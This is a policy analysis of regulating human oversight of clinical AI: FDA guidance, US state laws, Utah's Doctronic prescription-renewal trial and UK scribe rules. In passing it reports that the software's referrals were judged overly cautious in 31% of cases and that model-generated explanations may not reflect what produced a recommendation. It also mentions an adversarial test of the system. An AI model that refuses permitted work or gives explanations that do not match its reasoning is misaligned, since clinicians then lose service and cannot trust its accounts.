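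The FDA does not explain how a provider should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. Several antibiotics will often treat the same infection, and doctors disagree about which to try first. A reviewing doctor should also check whether there are other reasonable options, and a screen that shows one drug gives her less reason to do so.

The FDA made a similar point in its 2022 guidance, warning under Criterion 3 that automation bias may be more likely when software presents a single answer instead of a list, because the user is more likely to accept that answer without considering other information. In the 2026 version, the FDA dropped this warning and moved its general definition of automation bias to the discussion of urgency under Criterion 4. The change is consistent with the new leniency, but the guidance contains no evidence that the old concern was mistaken.

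*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, criticizes the FDA's treatment of automation bias from the other direction. It objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency still cites only one paper on the bias, from a 2004 aerospace conference. That paper is weak evidence for a rule about hospitals, but other research, including the 2010 review of complacency and bias, supports the concern.

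Other changes matter less. The FDA moved its objection to time-critical software from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, which makes little difference in practice. It also relaxed its advice on explaining the algorithm. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), providers may now be able to describe their general approach without setting out its logic, which should help those whose AI is hard to summarise in that way. The FDA also warns providers against overloading clinicians with information. A doctor with ten minutes per patient will probably learn more from half a page on the tool's weak points than from a forty-page validation report.

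### Intended review and actual review

All four criteria depend on what the provider intends. Criterion 4 requires that the software be meant to enable independent review, but nobody has to show that clinicians carry it out. The FDA says only that some providers may need to run usability tests. Software would not become a device merely because a doctor accepted every recommendation within five seconds. Experiments that plant wrong recommendations would reveal such a habit, but the criteria do not require them. The guidance is addressed mainly to providers, so it does not oblige hospitals to give doctors enough time for review.

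When conventional software matches a patient's record to a kidney disease guideline, the guideline is the basis for the recommendation and the doctor can read it. A language model can also cite a guideline and give fluent reasons, but it generates those reasons as text, and they may not reflect what produced the recommendation. For example, a model might recommend an antibiotic and cite the patient's recent hospital stay, but a stray phrase in the notes may have determined the choice without appearing in the explanation.

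This need not matter if the doctor can justify the antibiotic from the record and the guideline, however the model arrived at it, because she has then reviewed the recommendation independently in the ordinary sense. But the FDA also recommends that clinicians be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In another of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails Criterion 4 partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the result. A language model will list influential variables on request, but the doctor cannot tell whether the list is right. A persuasive explanation might even make a wrong recommendation harder to reject.

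The guidance does not address this problem. It mentions AI only as one example of a method that a provider might describe. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how AI products could meet the criteria. It says the unresolved cases include chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals like those Utah is testing.

### The case for a lighter approach

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in January, said the agency was getting "out of the way" of decision support that doctors find useful. Supporters of this approach worry that providers will limit their products' capabilities to avoid regulation. National Law Review reports that the former commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who feared the 2022 policy would have this effect. The Washington think tank AEI argues that device regulation could keep AI tools out of electronic patient records, where they could combine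 data from many sources.

The old rule on single recommendations was also awkward when a patient had only one appropriate treatment. The software provider seemed to have to list other treatments as well or accept that the software would be classed as a device. Listing inappropriate treatments would not have helped the doctor and might have misled her.

These are good reasons not to regulate a tool that looks up a published guideline, but they are less convincing for the most ambitious products. AEI hopes that tools connected to patient records will "generate novel clinical insights", but a doctor will find it hardest to review a conclusion she could not have reached from the same record herself. The FDA might reply that the software must still rely on well-understood and accepted sources. That requirement restricts the software's inputs more than the model's conclusions.

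### The American Medical Association's proposals

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and call for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. The association also plans to develop standards for clinical decision support with specialty societies, regulators and AI developers. Pierce (2026), in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the standards could require tools to identify the sources of their evidence and explain their output.

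Attribution is probably the more useful of the two for language models, because a doctor can open a cited trial and see whether it supports the recommendation. She cannot check the model's account of its own reasoning in the same way. Both help only if she has time to review them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called on the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk. It asked Congress for tighter limits on chatbots that talk directly to patients. According to Medical Economics, it wants a statutory ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, with FDA review for any tool that does either. It argued that a disclaimer should not exempt a chatbot from review, since a conversation can move from casual talk to something close to therapy within one session.

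*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a campaign by other health care organisations for the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The organisations argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Criterion 4, by contrast, exempts software on the assumption that the clinician relies on her own judgement.

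### When the software is a device

US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14. Human review is one of several safeguards the FDA can consider when it assesses a product's risks, but it does not remove the need for assessment. For example, software that plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans is still a device even though a clinician reviews each plan.

Supervision can still make a product easier to clear. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, whose product the FDA cleared in December 2025. The consultancy describes the product as a narrow language-model function supervised by a clinician, in which the model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. However, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may define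 generative AI differently, or the cleared product may not be on sale.

The FDA's main step since January has been a discussion paper on generative AI, published on 18 August 2026. The agency's web page for the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper would assess the risk of a function by what it does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity:

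1. giving information without directing anyone to act;
2. directing someone to take an action;
3. taking action under a health professional's supervision;
4. acting fully autonomously.

The risk of medical software can depend as much on the consequences of its use as on its autonomy. In the paper's examples, as Innolitics recounts them, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain also ranks as high risk, although it is only information. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Software for patients may rank as riskier still, because patients cannot check what it tells them.

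The paper also describes an approach based on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would test the finished product's knowledge and safety behaviour, confirm its performance in more realistic settings and keep assessing it after release, and the FDA would review the evidence. For systems that carry out several steps on their own, the manufacturer would also test whether they stop for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. After release, independent clinicians might review a sample of real outputs, and the FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of the monitoring. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make sampled review more important, and patients would bear more of the risk until the reviewers found a problem.

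The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments, with sharply different advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both autonomy and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

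The discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, so the uncertainty around Criterion 4 remains. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through the individual products it cleared.

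## US state law: decisions reserved to clinicians, and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

The FDA regulates medical products, but the states decide who may practise medicine. Software that satisfies every federal rule can still break state law if it does something only a licensed person may do. General licensing statutes, most of them much older than AI, already reserve diagnosis and prescribing to clinicians. Some legislatures have now added laws that mention AI by name, which differ in what they require clinicians to do.

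### Laws in California, Illinois and Texas

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so signing a software-generated list of refusals would not be enough. The ban does not mention approvals, presumably because a wrong refusal deprives the patient of treatment, while the insurer bears the expense of a wrong approval. The law sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could still give one physician several hundred refusals to consider in a day.

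Illinois reserves therapeutic conversations, as well as therapeutic decisions, for licensed therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets therapists use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping notes, provided they take full responsibility for the output. If the AI works from a recorded session, the therapist needs the client's written consent. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or talk to clients as a therapist would, and later review does not make such a conversation lawful. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

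Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their licence. They must tell patients that they use AI and review all records created with it, to the standard that the Texas Medical Board sets for medical records. This review duty does not require practitioners to form their own view before they read the AI's output.

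State and federal law also reserve prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Utah has such a rule, but in October 2025 it agreed not to enforce it against one company.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign agreements that relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The regulator responsible for the field must also sign. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors. The published text is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but all the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement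 set a term of 12 months, and the service it covers went live in January 2026.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software queries Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, to check for a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

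The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

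### Three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, physicians review less as the trial progresses:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision retrospectively.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the referred cases each quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

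The trial therefore moves from case-by-case review to retrospective review and then to sampled review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every case. State officials also wrote in April 2026 that a clinician must review each phase-two prescription soon after the system issues it.

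The state has since changed how it counts the first 250. The agreement counted patients. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trial would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move. This is an improvement because the list has about 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug. Doctors could have approved 250 blood pressure renewals without learning how the system handles blood thinners.

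The retrospective phase protects patients more for renewals than it would for many other decisions, because a physician who spots a mistake the next morning can phone the patient before he has taken most of a 90-day supply. This works only if the review is prompt, and the agreement sets no deadline for it.

Doctronic's agreement also sets no passing scores for the measures it requires, such as how often physicians agree with the software. Later agreements are stricter. Physicians must agree with the software of Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

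### The physician named on the prescription

The office says in its FAQ that each renewed prescription is issued under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. From phase two onwards, that physician does not have to see the case before the pharmacist fills the prescription.

The office also describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce several provisions on unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other clinicians. An injured patient can still sue. But the threat of losing a licence is one of the main reasons to trust a doctor's signature, and the state has removed that threat for physicians who serve only as the named prescriber.

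The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber and leaves it to patients to do so. The company does send its data to Surescripts, so a doctor whose records system connects to that network could look up the renewal. The patient's doctor is probably the person best placed to notice that the drug no longer suits the patient, but has no role in any of the three phases.

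### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, with the trial still in phase one, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review the recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the recommendation in 97% of cases.

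The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Across both renewal recommendations and referrals, the first reviewer agreed with the software about 85% of the time.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If there had been 250 requests, for example, 180 would have led to recommendations to renew. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of those recommendations, and about five would have remained in dispute after the second review.

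The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise it. They did not review the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which they might have questioned. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that comparison rests on the same second reviews, it comes from the hardest cases, where doctors would be expected to disagree.

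The reviewers also relied on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the software did not ask the right question, the physician would see an interview that looked complete and agree. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern in May. He noted that patients leave out parts of their history, sometimes on purpose, and that the system can only be as good as what they tell it.

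Still, the disagreements do not seem to have been dangerous. After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases on a published scale, with none above "minor-to-moderate". A third party that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

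Doctronic would have failed the 98% standard that Utah later set for Legion, since its figures were 91% and 97%, though the two companies' figures may not measure quite the same thing. Doctronic could not fail under the first agreement because it set no pass mark. Including one would have given the state a firmer basis for its phase-two decision.

Overly cautious referrals made up almost 9% of all requests, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. State officials welcomed the caution in their data sheet and said they were not rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic loosens the system, physicians will have tested a more cautious version than the one patients use, and the count towards 250 should arguably start again.

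### How much a shrinking sample can reveal

Even a perfect result in phase one would leave some uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, or 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals, so 1.2% would be the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence.

| Renewals checked with no errors found | Upper bound on the true error rate (95%) |
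|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Phase two adds a lot of evidence because it keeps full review for four times as many patients. An error rate of 0.3% may be acceptable for allergy tablets, but for a drug that prevents strokes and can cause fatal bleeding, that would depend on what the errors were.

In phase three, most renewals take effect without anyone ever checking them. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, 1% were wrong and physicians checked a random tenth, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one error. With a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, the chance would fall to 39%. On average, the larger sample would contain one of the month's ten errors, and the other nine patients would keep taking the wrong medicine unless someone else noticed.

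Sampling measures the system much better than it protects these patients. The sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error within three months, so the state would soon learn that something was wrong. Rarer errors could stay hidden for much longer. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, physicians who check 100 a month have a 30% chance of finding no mistakes in a year.

All these figures depend on the reviewer recognising every error she sees. If she catches only half, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%, and the monthly chance of finding an error in a sample of 100 falls from 63% to 39%. The figures also depend on errors being independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. A faulty rule about one pair of drugs might affect every patient who takes both and nobody else, and a random sample could miss all of them. The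 same number of reviews could be more useful if physicians checked a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years without that assessment.

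The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that the trial was already operating at the standard of care, since a physician reviewed every decision in phase one. They said medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they offered to involve the board more in future. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and suggested that writing it outside a public meeting had bypassed the state's open-meetings law. The board, whose role is advisory, ratified its letter unanimously at its public meeting on 21 May.

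The state's reply answered the claim that patients were in danger in April well, but it did not answer the board's main argument. If every refill needs a clinician's judgement, phases two and three are wrong in principle, even if phase one succeeds. The state needed to show either that the software can exercise that judgement or that clinicians apply little of it to ordinary refills anyway.

The AI office made the second argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. It said that covering doctors often approve refill requests from a queue, paying limited attention to recent tests, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of some medicines, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Delay can also harm patients, since those who do not take their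 medicine have worse outcomes, and a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

The comparison is fair, and critics who measure the software against an ideal doctor should take it seriously. But the office acknowledges the comparison's limits in its memo. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember him, while Doctronic's software has only a text conversation and a record of past prescriptions. The office also accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial is meant for.

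The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record for renewal, but decided against it because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they might gain the most from the service. Doctronic must instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. The office justified this partly by saying that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes laboratory tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug, and for those on three drugs that prevent blood clots, so the list evidently still included some of the drugs that most need a full record.

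The memo also proposed that, before renewing any of these three clot-preventing drugs, the software ask about bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned surgery, and send the case to a physician if the patient answers yes to any of these questions. The office also wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, taken off the list. Doctronic has since removed it, along with butalbital, a headache medicine. These changes suggest that the board's complaint had some effect, although the state never suspended the trial.

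### Liability and drift

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting AI renewals from the cap. The office's FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against AI errors or cover the cost themselves.

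Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, assessed the trial in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. In a later interview carried by Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said courts had not settled the question, mostly because no one had yet brought it before them. She considers most of the drugs low-risk. She worries more about "scope creep", in which officials approve one narrow use and soon find they have allowed much more AI than they intended.

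Gerke and colleagues also assessed the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cited both articles in a letter to the AI office, arguing that reviewing only an initial subset of cases leads towards human review that is "episodic rather than continuous". This accurately describes phase three, and the state would probably agree. Public Citizen considers this move dangerous, but it is the purpose of the state's trial, provided that the evidence from each phase justifies the next. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

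### Expansion to diagnosis and new prescriptions

By October 2026, Utah had approved several more trials. Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Nolla Health's software diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels, so it can start a treatment that no doctor has chosen. Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes a trial of postpartum physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

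Mello's prediction has come true in one sense, since Utah went from refills to diagnosis within a year. But the new trials have tighter conditions. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and it never misses a condition that should have stopped it. Physicians then review the software's decisions weekly, and later check at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event pauses the autonomous service and restores full physician review. Outside auditors examine decision logs and test the safeguards.

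The 95% pass mark is lower than Legion's 98%, although Nolla's software makes a more consequential decision. The two-physician rule and the low risk of acne creams may justify the lower mark, but the state has not published a general method for setting pass marks. It does say in the FAQ, sensibly, that it becomes less willing to test a use as the potential harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

Utah's permission covers only state rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, although a spokesperson told reporters that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. A company could therefore pass all of Utah's tests and still depend on federal regulators continuing not to intervene.

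### Whether software could hold a licence

Officials disagree about how autonomous the system would become. The state's April letter described phase three as semi-autonomous. On the four-level scale in the FDA's August discussion paper, phase one fits the third level, in which software acts under a health professional's supervision. Phase two could fit the third or fourth level, depending on whether reviewing renewals afterward counts as supervision. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals would take effect without a physician reading them, and those decisions would be fully autonomous.

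Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah's trial already amounts to giving a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks the software should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. In *Health Affairs*, he called for a licensing framework with a common standard for judging whether AI is ready to practise.

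Utah is considering something similar. Its slides for the medical board list "physician licensure" among four possible long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. Another model would keep the AI under a physician's supervision. About 40 more proposals were waiting for review in the spring, which gave officials a practical reason to want a standard test instead of negotiating separately with each company.

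Medical organisations mostly think that only people should hold a licence. The American Medical Association's June policies, which treat AI as an assistive tool, fit that view. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, advised that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. After the federation's 2026 conference, members of Utah's board reported that many attendees shared their concerns about Doctronic. Even supporters of the trial avoid calling it a licence. In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the underlying law said the trial reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

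Licensing software would have some advantages over licensing doctors. Examiners could test the system on thousands of cases before any patient used it, and suspending its licence would stop every copy at once. But a doctor's licence covers the same person who passed the exam, whereas a company can replace its model overnight, so regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test. Any penalty would also have to fall on the company, because the threat of losing a career doesn't deter software.

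The human-only rule also has a weakness, as Utah's trial shows. A state can require a physician's name on every prescription and still let software make nearly all the decisions. If legislators want the licence to mean that a doctor has exercised judgement, they would have to limit how many renewals one physician can sign for, or require the physician to read each one. Either rule would lose much of the saving that made the trial attractive. If legislators are willing to let software decide, they could say so openly, set in advance the standard it must meet, and hold the company responsible for the result.

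## UK health care: clinician responsibility and staged authorisation

In England, NHS guidance requires a clinician to check the notes that AI tools called ambient scribes take during appointments. These tools listen to the conversation and draft a summary for the patient's record or a letter to another hospital. NHS England issued the guidance in spring 2026 with input from the Information Commissioner's Office, as Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported on 2 April. Utah, by contrast, is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a doctor reading them.

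### Checking an AI-drafted note

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires doctors to check the output every time they use a scribing tool, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and to correct any mistakes before the information enters the record. If the tool has translated the conversation, someone who understands the other language may also need to check the draft. Patients don't have to give explicit consent, but doctors must tell them about the tool at the start and not use it if a patient objects.

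The guidance makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. It also suggests that letters include a line stating that a professional has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

This is a reasonable rule for most appointments, because the doctor was in the room and knows what the patient said before she sees the draft. The physicians who reviewed Utah's renewals relied on what the software had gathered. But the doctor's memory of an appointment fades quickly. A GP who checks her notes at the end of the morning may have to remember 15 conversations, and NHS England sets no deadline in hours or days for checking them.

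Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a companion document for managers who introduce these tools, warns that an AI scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. A doctor would probably notice that mistake, but she is less likely to notice that a fluent summary has left out a passing mention of chest pain. The document lists automation bias as a risk to mitigate, and recommends staff training and continuing audits of clinical notes.

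Those audits may have little evidence to draw on, because the organisation can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. Deletion protects privacy, but an auditor who has only the finished note cannot tell that it omits the chest pain. NHS England lets organisations keep recordings for longer to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy, so a hospital could keep a random sample for a few weeks and compare it with the signed notes.

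### When review keeps a tool out of device law

In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, announced that some scribes are not medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. According to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, a scribe is still a device if it is meant to support diagnosis or acts automatically, for example by placing orders that no clinician has reviewed. As under the FDA's fourth criterion, the clinician's review now helps to keep the software outside device regulation.

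NHS England had previously advised that a scribe using generative AI to summarise would probably be a medical device. It also expected companies on its national supplier list to register with the MHRA in at least Class I, the lowest risk class. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* criticises the departure from that policy. The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the products' accuracy, though they have not been trained to do so.

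Class I registration was a weak safeguard because manufacturers declare it themselves, but device law also requires them to monitor a product after they have sold it. Providers of unregulated scribes have no such legal duty, though they must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard, which applies to all its digital products. More therefore depends on each hospital's audits and on the doctor who signs the note.

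### Staged authorisation

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations for a new regulatory framework. The MHRA had set up the Commission a year earlier as an independent advisory body. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an NHS eye specialist, and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes them as saying that existing rules suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". AI products may change rapidly and perform differently from one hospital to the next.

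The Commission therefore recommended staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. It would work roughly like this:

1. A new model starts work under close supervision and tight restrictions, for example in hospitals that can show they are ready to manage it.
2. The manufacturer and the hospital gather evidence on how it performs with real patients, using extra risk controls.
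3. If the evidence is good enough, the MHRA grants fuller authorisation.

Patients could get a promising tool sooner, and the MHRA would learn things that laboratory tests cannot show, but the first patients would bear more of the uncertainty. Utah's trial follows a similar logic, but the Commission wants a general route to market instead of separate agreements with individual companies. The MHRA would still have to decide whether close supervision means reviewing every case or only a sample, and what pass mark a new model must reach.

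The comparison with learner drivers is slightly misleading because a driver who passes the test no longer needs supervision. Full authorisation would presumably let a company sell its tool more widely, but it would not settle whether the software may act alone, and a clinician might still have to approve each output.

Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* summarises minutes of a Commission meeting, seen by the *Health Service Journal*. The commissioners proposed that oversight of AI capable of autonomous decisions should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals. An AI agent would have to show its ability over time before it took on more complex work. It might begin by drafting discharge letters, then propose changes to a patient's medicines for a doctor to approve, and only much later make some of those changes itself. The MHRA's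 summary of the final recommendations includes staged authorisation but not the comparison with professionals.

Staged authorisation is attractive because hospitals already know how to supervise trainees. However, a consultant gives a junior doctor harder cases partly because the doctor has learned from easier ones. An AI model usually doesn't learn from the cases it handles unless its developer retrains it. Six months of accurate discharge letters would therefore be good evidence of how well a model writes discharge letters, but weak evidence of how well it handles tasks involving medicines. Each new kind of work would need its own period of close supervision.

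### Monitoring after deployment

The Commission also recommended that AI medical devices be monitored continuously throughout their working lives. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for reporting any decline. The Commission wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which hospitals report concerns about devices to the MHRA. It also wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents.

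Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but individual clinicians would find such changes hard to detect. If an update to an AI scribe raised the share of notes with a serious error from 1% to 2%, a GP who writes 25 notes a day would see, on average, one extra error every four days, and might put it down to chance. An organisation with 2,000 notes a day would have 20 extra errors daily, which it would soon notice if doctors recorded their corrections.

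The MHRA describes this recommendation as covering medical devices, so it would not apply to the scribes that the agency placed outside device law in July. But the Commission also asked for a clearer definition of a medical device, which could change which products count.

### The liability sink

Critics call a clinician a "liability sink" when she takes the blame for risks she could not realistically manage. US writers use a similar term, "liability sponge". It is fair to hold a GP responsible for signing a note that contains a diagnosis she never made, but not for failing to discover that an update had doubled the error rate, which only the provider or a large deployer could have seen. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes makes the user accountable for the accuracy of every note, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

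Who pays compensation is a separate and less settled question. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted", with limited case law. If nobody can establish who else is liable, or the supplier lacks adequate cover, the claim may fall on the NHS trust that runs the hospital, or on the GP practice. These organisations owe patients a duty of care they cannot delegate. A trust might therefore pay damages while the doctor still faced a complaint to their professional regulator.

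The Commission proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, health care organisations, professionals and regulators, each with distinct duties. Contracts would set out the risk controls that the manufacturer and hospital had each promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Hospitals would get a toolkit to judge whether they were ready for a product. The Commission also said the Department of Health and Social Care "should convene relevant healthcare organisations" across the UK, to ensure that "patients have access to redress" when care falls below a reasonable standard. Under this recommendation, the department would organise discussions, but an injured patient would not gain a new claim against anyone.

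The Medical Protection Society welcomed the Commission's recognition of the liability sink, but its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, called it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product can claim from its producer without proving negligence, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. Townley argued that clearer rules would protect doctors from blame for software errors and give developers a reason to design safer products.

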